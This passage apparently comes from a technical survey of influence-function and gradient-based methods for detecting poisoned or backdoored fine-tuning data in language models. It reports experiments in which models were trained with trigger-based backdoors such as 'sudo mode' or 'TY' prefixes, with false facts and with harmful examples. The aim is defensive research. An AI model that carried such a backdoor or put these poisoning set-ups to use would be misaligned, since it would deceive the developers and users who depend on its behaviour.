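Bae and colleagues accept that the estimate is often a poor match for retraining a neural network without the example, but argue that the PBRF is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is often enough for detection. However, an investigator can't conclude from a high score that the model would have been safe without that example. The PBRF is also an awkward reference for a model that an attacker has already poisoned. Its first term runs over all the training data, including the poisoned examples, so it penalises the model for losing the backdoor as well as for losing normal behaviour.

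### Following the path of training

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of a change on a fresh run, and the PBRF measures it on the finished model. TracIn is the simplest of the methods that instead follow the run that produced the model. Each training step on z moves the parameters by about −ηg, where η is the learning rate (the step size). This changes the target's loss by about −ηqᵀg, with q and g computed at that step. TracIn sums ηqᵀg over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It doesn't require the parameters to be at a minimum or use an inverse Hessian, but it ignores how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones.

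Unrolling accounts for this by following a small change through every later update. In the two-parameter model, suppose training continues from the minimum at a learning rate of 0.05, with a weight of 1 on example b. At each step, the pull of the other data first multiplies b's existing shift by 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995, and then b adds 0.05 to the shift's length. The length is 0.95 after 20 steps and 9.9 after 1,000. It approaches 10, the undamped influence estimate, only in the long run. Example a pulls in the steep direction, and its shift reaches its full length of 0.1 within a few steps.

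After 20 steps, the shift of b is about ten times as long as that of a, but the undamped formula gives a ratio of a hundred. With a damping of 1, the formula is nearly right, giving shifts of 0.91 for b and 0.09 for a. As Bae and colleagues mention, this is because stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on distance when the loss is quadratic. For a short fine-tuning run, light damping can therefore greatly exaggerate the shift of a rare example, because the run does not have time to move that far in a flat direction.

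Sindlinger and colleagues expected SOURCE and MAGIC, two methods based on unrolling, to match leave-one-out retraining more closely than ordinary influence functions do. They did not test either method because both scale poorly to many queries.

All these methods treat training as if it had a single outcome. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how an example changes the distribution of outcomes across training runs. Suppose a coding model omits a password check in 10% of its answers, whichever random seed the developer uses. After an attacker adds one example, nine in ten training runs produce a model that never omits the check, and the rest produce one that always does. A method that predicts only the average would miss this change, because the average is still 10%, but the developer now has a one-in-ten chance of deploying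 a dangerous model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used their framework to derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling, without assuming a convex loss. This gives the formula a justification besides the PBRF, but as with example b, a short training run may not approach the limit.

| Counterfactual | Question | Difficulty with poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | What if the model had trained without this example? | Other poisons can keep the backdoor in place |
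| PBRF | How would the current model change to fit this example better? | The answer does not predict retraining |
| Training path | How did this example move the model during the actual run? | The analyst needs checkpoints or other records of the run |
| Distribution over runs | How would this example change the range of possible models? | Checking the answer directly takes many runs |

### How the choice of question changes detection

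*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2024 study that found that influence functions do poorly on language models. The paper describes every influence score by the behaviour being measured, the change made to the data and the training process that follows. Two scores that differ in any of these can rank the same examples differently even when both are accurate.

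The first experiment used a simple classifier of clothing images with a single best solution, so the effects could be computed almost exactly. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The effects of one training step and of five steps gave nearly the same ranking, with a τ of 0.96. The rankings from one step and from the inverse-Hessian response had a τ of only 0.04, meaning about 52% of pairs were in the same order. The rankings for effects on the loss and on the logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, had a τ of 0.41. Approximation error can't explain these gaps, because the model met the formula's assumptions.

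The size of the weight change had a smaller effect. Increasing an image's weight by 0.00001 gave almost the same ranking as removing the image, with a τ of 0.98. Increasing it by 0.1 lowered τ to 0.77.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on school science questions for one epoch, using LoRA at rank 16. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a correct explanation followed by a wrong answer, such as that a car key is two feet long. Another 500 had the right answer after an irrelevant explanation, such as facts about water for a vocabulary question. The researchers scored each method by AUPRC, the average precision over all cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.10, the base rate for each kind of corruption.

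Methods that measured the effect on the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers. They scored 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the effect on the loss over the explanation. The order reversed for finding irrelevant explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the margin by which the chosen answer beat the others. An investigator who chose the wrong target would have missed most of the bad data and might have concluded that the set was clean.

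For the backdoor test, the researchers planted 500 examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a prompt contained both a trigger phrase and a certain context label. Another 500 paired the trigger with a different label and kept the right answer. After two epochs the backdoor worked on 81% of the prompts meant to set it off, while accuracy on the control prompts stayed at about 94%.

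| Method | Measured behaviour | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Gradient length | None | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Gradient similarity | Answer logit | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | Answer logit | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Gradient length is the measure in this test most similar to shift size, because it also needs no target, and it hardly beat chance. Among the top 5% of examples by gradient length, just under 10% were poisoned, about the same as in the whole dataset. But gradient length leaves out the curvature, so this result is only indirect evidence about shift size.

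Gradient similarity did much worse than TracIn with the same target, possibly because it uses only gradients from the final model. That model has already learned the poisoned answers, so its gradients on them may no longer be large. TracIn also counts gradients from earlier in training. If this explanation is right, influence functions computed on the final model could have the same weakness.

TracIn also got its best score only when the query contained the trigger and the target was the harmful answer, and an investigator may not know either. Its AUPRC fell from 0.87 to 0.31 when the same questions were used without the trigger, and to 0.06, worse than random, when the trigger was included but the target was the correct answer. It was also lower, at 0.46, on a Llama model that had learned the backdoor less well.

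The researchers checked each ranking by removing its top 500 examples and retraining. TracIn with the answer logit caught about 420 of the 500 poisons, and the attack's success rate fell to 5%, as low as after removing all of them. With the answer margin, TracIn caught about 370, and the rate was again 5%. LESS, another gradient-based method, caught about 120, and the rate stayed at 80%. Removing nearly a quarter of the poisons therefore had almost no effect, but removing about three-quarters worked as well as removing them all. Adding up separate influences would instead predict a steady decline, although the poisons that TracIn missed may also have been the weaker ones.

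The results of retraining also varied widely with the random seed. Removing the examples that TracIn chose by the loss on the whole response gave an average success rate of 56% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so a single run could have led to almost any conclusion about that ranking.

Methods also often disagree outside these tests. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Rankings agreed moderately among methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreement between methods of different kinds was low and depended on the task.

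### A controlled test in pretraining

In the tests on fine-tuned models, the experimenters knew which examples they had corrupted. An influence ranking is harder to check when the model learned something from ordinary text. Sindlinger and colleagues could check theirs because they had trained pairs of GPT-2-architecture models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, one on the full text and the other on the text without the sentences that had the chosen property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so they had good grounds to believe that the removed sentences were the source of the answers.

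The filtering worked well for grammar. At 5.6 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") from 75% to 50%, which is chance, and accuracy on words that need a negative context, such as "anymore", from 86% to 54%. It worked much less well for facts, lowering accuracy by only three or four percentage points. That left 52 usable facts for the model trained on a general corpus and 261 for the one trained on Wikipedia.

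Sindlinger and colleagues compared three treatments of the curvature. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. As a baseline they used BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. For each test sentence they took the ten top-ranked training sentences and counted how many contained the property:

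| Property | Best influence method, share of top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Order of words in questions | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "Anymore", "ever" and similar | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Using curvature therefore seems to help. But a keyword search beat every influence method on reflexive pronouns, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ in one telling word.

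These scores also come from a favourable set-up. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. An investigator who has only the model's output cannot make this comparison. For reflexive pronouns and negative contexts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. On facts, however, BM25 did substantially better with the correct sentence alone, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the name of the country.

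Many of the misses were still related to the property. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, for example because they gave only a place name and date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the rescaling of all gradients to equal length. This corrects for long, surprising examples, but it gives a single name in a very short text more weight, so it can favour short, trivial examples.

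The results apply only partly to poisoned fine-tuning data. The models learned natural properties from scratch using large numbers of varied sentences, while an attacker adds a few hundred similar examples to the fine-tuning data of a model already trained on the language. All the models used one architecture and one random seed, and the researchers scored a sample of five million sentences instead of the full corpus. They also measured signed influence on a known target, so the experiment did not test shift size. The ranking of the methods may also change, since Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which leaving out the curvature often worked as well as EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC.

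## Computing the shift for a large language model

The parameter-shift formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, but a large language model's Hessian is too large to store or invert. Researchers use substitutes that take less memory and computation, and some of these change which examples look unusual.

### Why the exact Hessian is out of reach

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its largest weight matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008, so each has about 45 million weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so the block for one such matrix has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill 8 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the block would take about 10²³ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. A machine that did 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly three years,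 and the model has many such matrices.

Koh and Liang approximated the inverse by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods often need thousands of steps. That is tolerable for signed influence on a single target, because the analyst can compute H⁻¹q once and then multiply it by each example's gradient. Shift size requires computing H⁻¹g separately for every example, so scoring 10,000 prompts would take 10,000 of these long calculations. A detector therefore needs an inverse that it can prepare once and apply quickly to each prompt.

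### K-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which also appears in the PBRF, and sets the curvature between different weight matrices to zero. This block-diagonal approximation leaves out how a change in one layer can cancel or reinforce a change in another, but it lets the analyst invert each block separately.

The blocks are still too large, and K-FAC shrinks them by using the form of the gradient in a linear layer. The layer multiplies its input a, a list of 4,096 numbers, by the weight matrix to produce 11,008 outputs. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. For one token, the gradient of the weight that connects input j to output i is dᵢaⱼ, so 15,104 numbers determine all 45 million entries. The curvature for a pair of weights is the average over many tokens of the product of their gradients, dᵢaⱼdₖaₗ. K-FAC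 calculates d for this average using a next token drawn from the model's predictions.

K-FAC then assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, which splits the average in two:

E[dᵢdₖaⱼaₗ] ≈ E[dᵢdₖ] E[aⱼaₗ].

The values of E[aⱼaₗ] form the input factor A, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and those of E[dᵢdₖ] form the output factor S, which is 11,008 by 11,008. Together they have about 138 million entries, or half a gigabyte. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S, and it replaces the full block. The software never has to write this product out, because its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the example's gradient arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, the example's shift in this layer is proportional to S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The shift size is the length of the vector formed by joining the shifts from all layers.

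Damping complicates the inversion slightly, since A ⊗ S + λI is not a Kronecker product. A common solution is to damp each factor separately, inverting A + αI and S + βI. The product of the damped factors also contains βA ⊗ I and αI ⊗ S, so the added curvature is not the same in every direction, unlike in the PBRF. Quinzan and colleagues' detector keeps only the smaller factor of each pair and adds a fixed multiple of that factor's average diagonal entry, so that the damping follows the scale of the layer.

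The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first input is active on 60% of tokens, in text the model predicts poorly, where d² averages 1. The second is active on the other 40%, in boilerplate the model predicts almost perfectly, where d² averages 0.01. The true curvatures are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. K-FAC multiplies each input's frequency by the overall average of d², which is 0.604, and gets 0.36 and 0.24. Without damping, a gradient of length 1 along the second input should produce a shift of 250, but K-FAC gives about 4. A surprising line planted in routine boilerplate could have such a gradient, and K-FAC would greatly underestimate its shift.

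### What EK-FAC adds

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, fixes the error in this example. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks vectors, and its eigenvalues give the amounts. In K-FAC, each eigenvector of the block combines an eigenvector of A with one of S, and the curvature along it is the product of their eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction, which recovers 0.6 and 0.004 here. Damping also becomes simple, because the analyst can add λ to each measured value.

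The correction takes another pass over the data. For the matrix above, it also requires storing 45 million measured values on top of the 138 million entries in the eigenvectors, a total of about four numbers per weight. EK-FAC cannot rotate the directions, so some error remains wherever the true directions are not combinations of an input direction and an output direction.

EK-FAC allowed Grosse and colleagues to apply influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters in 2023. Computing the gradients of the candidate training texts now took more computation than the inverse, because they had to compute every gradient again for each group of queries. They compressed the query gradients to hold many in memory at once, so that each pass over the training texts served more queries.

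Detectors based on shift size or self-influence avoid that problem because they need no queries. They can compute each example's gradient, apply the inverse and keep only one number. Once the factors are ready, scoring a dataset takes one pass.

### Projecting and compressing gradients

An analyst who wants to trace many outputs back to the same training set can avoid repeated work by computing each training gradient once and storing it. At 45 million numbers per matrix, the gradients must first be compressed. LoGra and TrackStar multiply each gradient matrix by a random matrix on either side, which reduces both dimensions. Dividing both by 128, for example, leaves 32 × 86 = 2,752 numbers. This random projection preserves the dot products between gradients on average. The curvature matrix for the projected gradients has only 2,752² entries, or about 7.6 million, so the analyst can invert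 it directly.

LoRIF compresses the projected matrix further by storing only one column of 86 numbers and one row of 32 whose product comes closest to it. This rank-1 approximation takes 118 numbers instead of 2,752, which leaves room for a finer projection. Dividing the dimensions by 16 instead of 128 gives 256 × 688 = 176,128 numbers, but the rank-1 version needs only 944. The curvature matrix for this projection would have 31 billion entries, so LoRIF keeps only the directions with the most curvature, 256 per layer for OLMo, and gives the others no curvature except the damping.

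Li and colleagues compared the methods on OLMo's 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. LoGra with the coarse projection stored 1,639 GiB and took 782 seconds to score 1,000 queries. LoRIF with the fine projection stored 647 GiB and took 470 seconds. They then trained the model for one step on each method's eight highest-ranked examples for a query and measured how much the probability of the query's response rose. The rise was 0.99% for LoRIF and 0.55% for LoGra. Building the LoRIF index took 72 hours on one H200 graphics processor, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. They also built an index of 3.8 million examples for Apertus-70B, which they believe is the first reusable index of this kind for a model with 70 billion parameters.

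These tests all measure signed influence, and the same compression may preserve shift size less accurately. Suppose we project the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, onto the single direction (1, 1)/√2. Examples a and b then have the same projected gradient, 0.71, and the same curvature, 5.05, so each has a self-influence of about 0.1. This is correct for a, but the true value for b, whose gradient lies in the flat direction, is 10. Without damping, a projection can lower self-influence but cannot raise it. Real projections keep thousands of directions, so the effect should be milder.

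Keeping only the steepest directions causes the opposite error. If the analyst discards the curvature of 0.1 and uses damping of 0.1, the shift size of b is 10 instead of 5. Storing each gradient at rank 1 also loses part of its length. It kept 31% to 39% of the squared length on OLMo and 55% to 74% on Apertus-70B. The gradient of a single token is already rank 1 and loses nothing, so long and varied texts probably lose the most.

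Another difficulty affects groups of similar poisons. LoGra and LoRIF estimate curvature from the gradients of the training examples themselves, by adding up ggᵀ over the whole dataset. If k examples have the same gradient g, the self-influence of each is at most

‖g‖²/(k‖g‖² + λ),

which is less than 1/k. Each of 250 identical poisons would therefore score below 0.004, while a single odd but clean example could score close to 1. Real poisons are seldom identical, but the more they have in common, the more they lower one another's scores.

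### Dropping the curvature

Gradient similarity, the approach behind TracIn, omits the curvature. LESS uses only the gradients of the LoRA adapters and replaces the dot product with the cosine, which depends on the gradients' directions but not their lengths. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) adopts the LESS formula partly because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleLoRIF, the version that needs the fewest computing resources yet for large fine-tuning sets. It projects each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix and stores the matrix's rank-1 approximation as two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. This reduces storage from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. To compare two examples, SimpleLoRIF multiplies the dot product of their u lists by the dot product of their v lists for each layer, then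 adds up the results. This gives the dot product of the two approximate gradients without rebuilding either.

The other way to reduce computation is to use only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the model. The software still runs each text forward through the whole network, but it carries the gradient back through only those four blocks. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so skipping most of it cuts the total to little more than a third. This also frees memory for larger batches.

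Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well the similarity scores predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little. Even the four-block predictions were far from perfect, and layers that work for mathematics may not work for detecting backdoors.

With these savings, the researchers processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 processors. They computed the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. If computing time grew in proportion to model size, a model with seven billion parameters would need about 12 hours on the same processors. Using a small model in place of the one under investigation is reasonable for screening data before training, but riskier for auditing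 a model that may already have a backdoor, because the small model has not learned the backdoor.

Reddy and colleagues argue that they can omit the curvature because they use the scores only to rank examples, but curvature can change the ranking. In the two-parameter model, b had five times the signed influence of a. Without curvature, a has twenty times the influence of b. The better argument for their choice is that the ranking worked. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to a set of unsafe responses and trained Qwen 3 1.7B on the rest. An attack that searches for text to make the model comply with harmful requests then succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 48% after training on the full dataset and 47% after a language model had chosen what to remove. None of the baselines was the same method with curvature included, so we can't tell how much omitting it affected the results.

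SimpleLoRIF also needs a target, such as the unsafe responses here or the harmful answers that Reddy and colleagues used to trace insecure training code. Without a target, it can use only the length of the gradient, which did barely better than chance in the backdoor test on Qwen3-8B.

### What the curvature buys

The evidence on curvature depends on what researchers use the scores for. Li and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the results of retraining. They took 100 random halves of a text collection, trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) five times on each, and recorded the loss on 487 test passages. To predict the losses for each half, they added up the influence scores of its examples. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

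| Method | Uses curvature | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Yes | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | Yes | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | Yes | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | Yes | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | Yes | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | No | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

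Using curvature raised the correlation from 0.06 for the plain dot product to 0.31 for LoGra. Both methods used gradients of the same projected size and took the same time. Some of the gain may come from scaling down very large gradients, which the cosine would also do. The gap was much smaller in the one-step test on OLMo, at 0.55% against 0.41%, but a single training step follows the raw gradient, so that test favours methods without curvature.

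Kachler and colleagues got a different result when they looked for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Using Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, they ranked the conversations by similarity to a set of known toxic examples. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.007. On two versions of the pool, LESS scored 0.66 and 0.76, and gradient similarity scored 0.63 and 0.69. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with a simple formula for LoRA adapters, scored 0.15 and 0.18 and took more than three times as long as gradient similarity. Its low scores may reflect a poor approximation more than a problem with using curvature. In a test of finding training sentences that expressed a given fact, the three methods were nearly equal, with between 47% and 50% of the relevant sentences in the top 50.

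Toxic examples resemble the known toxic ones, so the direction of the gradient may be enough to find them. Predicting the effect of retraining also requires the curvature, which estimates how much each parameter change would raise the loss on the other data.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate curvature gives better scores. They used networks small enough for the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix usually predicted retraining best, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The researchers also broke down the total loss between the exact Hessian and K-FAC by step. These are the shares for a network with eight layers:

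| Step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Lost accuracy of scores, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Lost accuracy of scores, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A small error in the curvature can reduce accuracy more than a large one. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the lost accuracy. That loss matters for forecasting retraining, but the switch is not an error when estimating the PBRF, which is defined using the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that K-FAC's eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the loss in influence quality. Their breakdown supports this for the error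 in five of eight settings, but the eigenvalues' share of the lost accuracy never exceeds 46%.

The networks were tiny, and none was a transformer. The researchers also used no damping, which would have reduced the differences in flat directions. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with compressed gradients, saw no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction, and used K-FAC instead. The correction's extra pass over the data may therefore gain little once compression has removed much of the detail.

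A ranking is enough for an analyst who plans to inspect the top 50 examples or remove the top 20%. It can't show whether the dataset contains poison, since every dataset has a top 50. To test that, the analyst has to compare the scores with those of benign examples scored the same way. The scores can be too large or too small, as long as they are wrong by the same factor for benign and malicious examples. K-FAC distorted the two shifts in the boilerplate example unequally, making one 1.7 times too long and the other 60 times too short. Accurate magnitudes matter most when an analyst adds up scores to predict the effect of removing a group, or compares scores between models.

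### When the training data are undisclosed

Methods that use curvature have to estimate it from data, but most developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not publish their training data. Quinzan and colleagues therefore use a curvature dataset, which they assume resembles the training data. For their coding models they chose part of The Stack v2, a large open collection of permissively licensed code that developers commonly use to pretrain such models. K-FAC needs only average statistics, which analysts usually estimate from a sample even when they have all the data, so the substitution is less drastic than it may seem.

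The assumption is hard to check, though, and shift size is sensitive to it. In the two-parameter model, the second parameter matters only for programs in an obscure language, and its curvature is 0.1. With damping of 0.1, the shift size of example b is 5. If the curvature dataset contains no programs in that language, the estimated curvature is zero and the shift size rises to 10. If it contains ten times too many of them, the estimated curvature is 1 and the shift size falls to 0.9. Changing only the curvature dataset can therefore change the shift size of the same example in the same model by a factor of eleven.

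Gaps in the dataset used to estimate curvature can cause false alarms about ordinary code that the model knows well, and overrepresented material can hide an attack. Comparing suspect prompts with benign ones corrects these errors only if the benign set includes code similar to that in the suspect prompts. Analysts can repeat the calculation with a second, independently collected curvature dataset and distrust any alarm that disappears.

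For a fine-tuned model, the analyst must also choose whether to compute the curvature from the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or both. Using pretraining data alone omits the fine-tuning examples' resistance to parameter changes, so specialised material the developer added on purpose may look anomalous. Including the fine-tuning set corrects this, but any poisoned examples in it also become part of the baseline for judging anomalies.

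## Finding poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set

A defender who suspects that a fine-tuning set is poisoned can search it in three ways, depending on what they already have. If they have a bad output from the trained model, they can rank the training examples by their influence on that output. If they know of a change that should alter a clean example's influence, such as reversing the meaning of a test sentence, they can look for examples whose influence doesn't change as expected. If they have neither, they can only compare the size or shape of the examples' gradients. This last method would be the most useful, because a backdoor may not yet have produced a bad output, but it works only if poisoned examples have different gradients from clean ones.

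### Tracing a bad output

Li and colleagues' 2024 study, which found that influence functions do poorly on language models, included a backdoor test. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, on harmful requests that ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". They used three datasets, with one, three and five triggers. For each bad response, they checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same trigger as the prompt. They compared three gradient-based methods with representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the training and test texts.

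| Share of top-ranked examples with the right trigger | Llama 2: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers | Mistral: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 72% | 33% | 43% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| LiSSA (repeated Hessian products) | 72% | 37% | 43% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| DataInf | 73% | 52% | 26% | 79% | 31% | 16% |
| Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

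The gradient-based methods did much worse with several triggers, though on Llama 2 two of them did slightly better with five triggers than with three. Part of the decline comes from a harder task, because an example with a different trigger counted as a miss even though it was also poisoned. These figures therefore don't measure how often the methods confused poisoned examples with clean ones.

In another test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and traced the resulting model's harmful responses back to its training data. On Llama 2, gradient similarity did worse than chance. It ranked a harmful example first for only 0.1% of test prompts, compared with 8% for a random choice. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have topped nearly every list, like the outliers that Barshan and colleagues found in image data. For instance, gradient similarity and LiSSA both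 traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for 98% of prompts but often missed the other harmful examples. Only about half of its top 20 were harmful, and on Mistral only 16%.

Li and colleagues gave three explanations for the poor results, one of which concerns the inverse Hessian. They expect the loss to curve in only a few directions after fine-tuning with LoRA. If so, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping, and influence ranks examples just as gradient similarity does. This fits the nearly identical scores of LiSSA and gradient similarity. But the argument depends on counting all directions equally, and the training examples' gradients lie mostly in the few curved directions, because those examples give the loss its curvature. An accurate inverse could therefore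 still change their ranking.

They also blame uncertain convergence. Throughout fine-tuning, DataInf's accuracy stayed low and unstable and closely followed that of gradient similarity, while representation similarity worked well.

The paper's most basic explanation is that parameter change does not match behaviour change, and it reports measurements of both. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved the parameters by 0.13 and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data also moved the parameters by 0.13, but changed the rate by 90.71 points. This is strong evidence against using the size of the shift to measure harm, but weaker evidence against signed influence, which also depends on the shift's direction and the chosen target.

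The same four researchers later combined activations with gradients in a method called RepT (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*). RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first contains the activations at the last token of the prompt, which roughly summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which indicates how those activations would have to change for the model to begin that response. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by the cosine between their combined list and that of the bad output.

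The tests used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The harmful and backdoor datasets each had about 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, and the backdoor's trigger was the prefix "TY". Two smaller datasets had 900 clean examples and 100 with a false fact, such as giving the symbol for sodium in answers about silver. The table shows the range of average precision across the three models.

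| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | False facts about silver | False facts about Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples that were bad | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.41–0.64 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–0.96 |

RepT was almost perfect, and on Llama 2 it took 0.4 hours, compared with 20 for the influence function. But the set-up suits a search by similarity, because the backdoor examples and the test cases all share a prefix and a change of tone, so nearly anything resembling the bad output is a poison. The cosine doesn't estimate how training on an example changed the model, so RepT would also flag a clean example that happened to resemble the bad output and miss a poison that worked without resembling it. RepT therefore looks like a good way to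 find suspects, and the defender can then test their effect by retraining without them.

### Changing the test case

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to cancel out the influence that outliers have on almost every prediction by measuring how much each training example's influence changes when they alter the test case. Their method is for image classifiers and starts from one image that the poisoned model misclassifies. They use EK-FAC to compute every training image's influence on that prediction. Then they blur, rotate or recolour the test image, pair it with a random label and compute the influence again.

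A poisoned training image supports the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so its influence should fall whenever the alteration breaks that link. Clean images' influence mostly changes little or in no consistent direction. Δ-Influence flags a training image when its influence drops sharply under nearly all the alterations.

The researchers tested three attacks on two datasets of 50,000 small images. One attack adds a patch to the corner of an image, and another adds a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct. When the researchers retrained without the images their method flagged, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset. Removing the images that plain EK-FAC flagged achieved this in only three.

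The precision was low, between 2.1% and 37.3%. With the faint pattern on the CIFAR-10 dataset, Δ-Influence caught all 500 poisons at a precision of 13.3%, so it must also have removed about 3,260 clean images. Test accuracy barely fell. Low precision is acceptable for repairing a model when data is plentiful, but not for accusing a supplier of poisoning the data.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisons, and its AUROC was 0.38, worse than chance. Yet removing the images it flagged stopped the attack completely, while removing only the 80.6% of poisons it missed left the attack's success rate at 100%. Most of the poisons apparently had no effect, but missing them still lowers a detector's recall and AUROC. The two removals are not fully comparable, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, whose removal may have helped.

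Δ-Influence depends on having a bad output to start from. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead cut recall for the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%, and the attack survived retraining. More bad outputs help, raising precision for the patch attack on a set of larger images from 49% with one bad output to 67% with five.

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The attack replaces people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples and labels the text positive regardless of its meaning. To find these examples, Li inverts the meaning of test sentences, for instance by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the front. A clean example that made the model more likely to call the original sentence positive should have the opposite influence on the inverted one. A poisoned example that ties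 a name to a positive answer should keep its influence, because the inversion leaves the name in place.

Li reports results for a sample of 1,000 examples, of which 33 (3.3%) were poisoned. The detector used either one inversion or six transformations, with several rules for combining them. The reported precision and recall determine how many examples each rule flagged and its accuracy.

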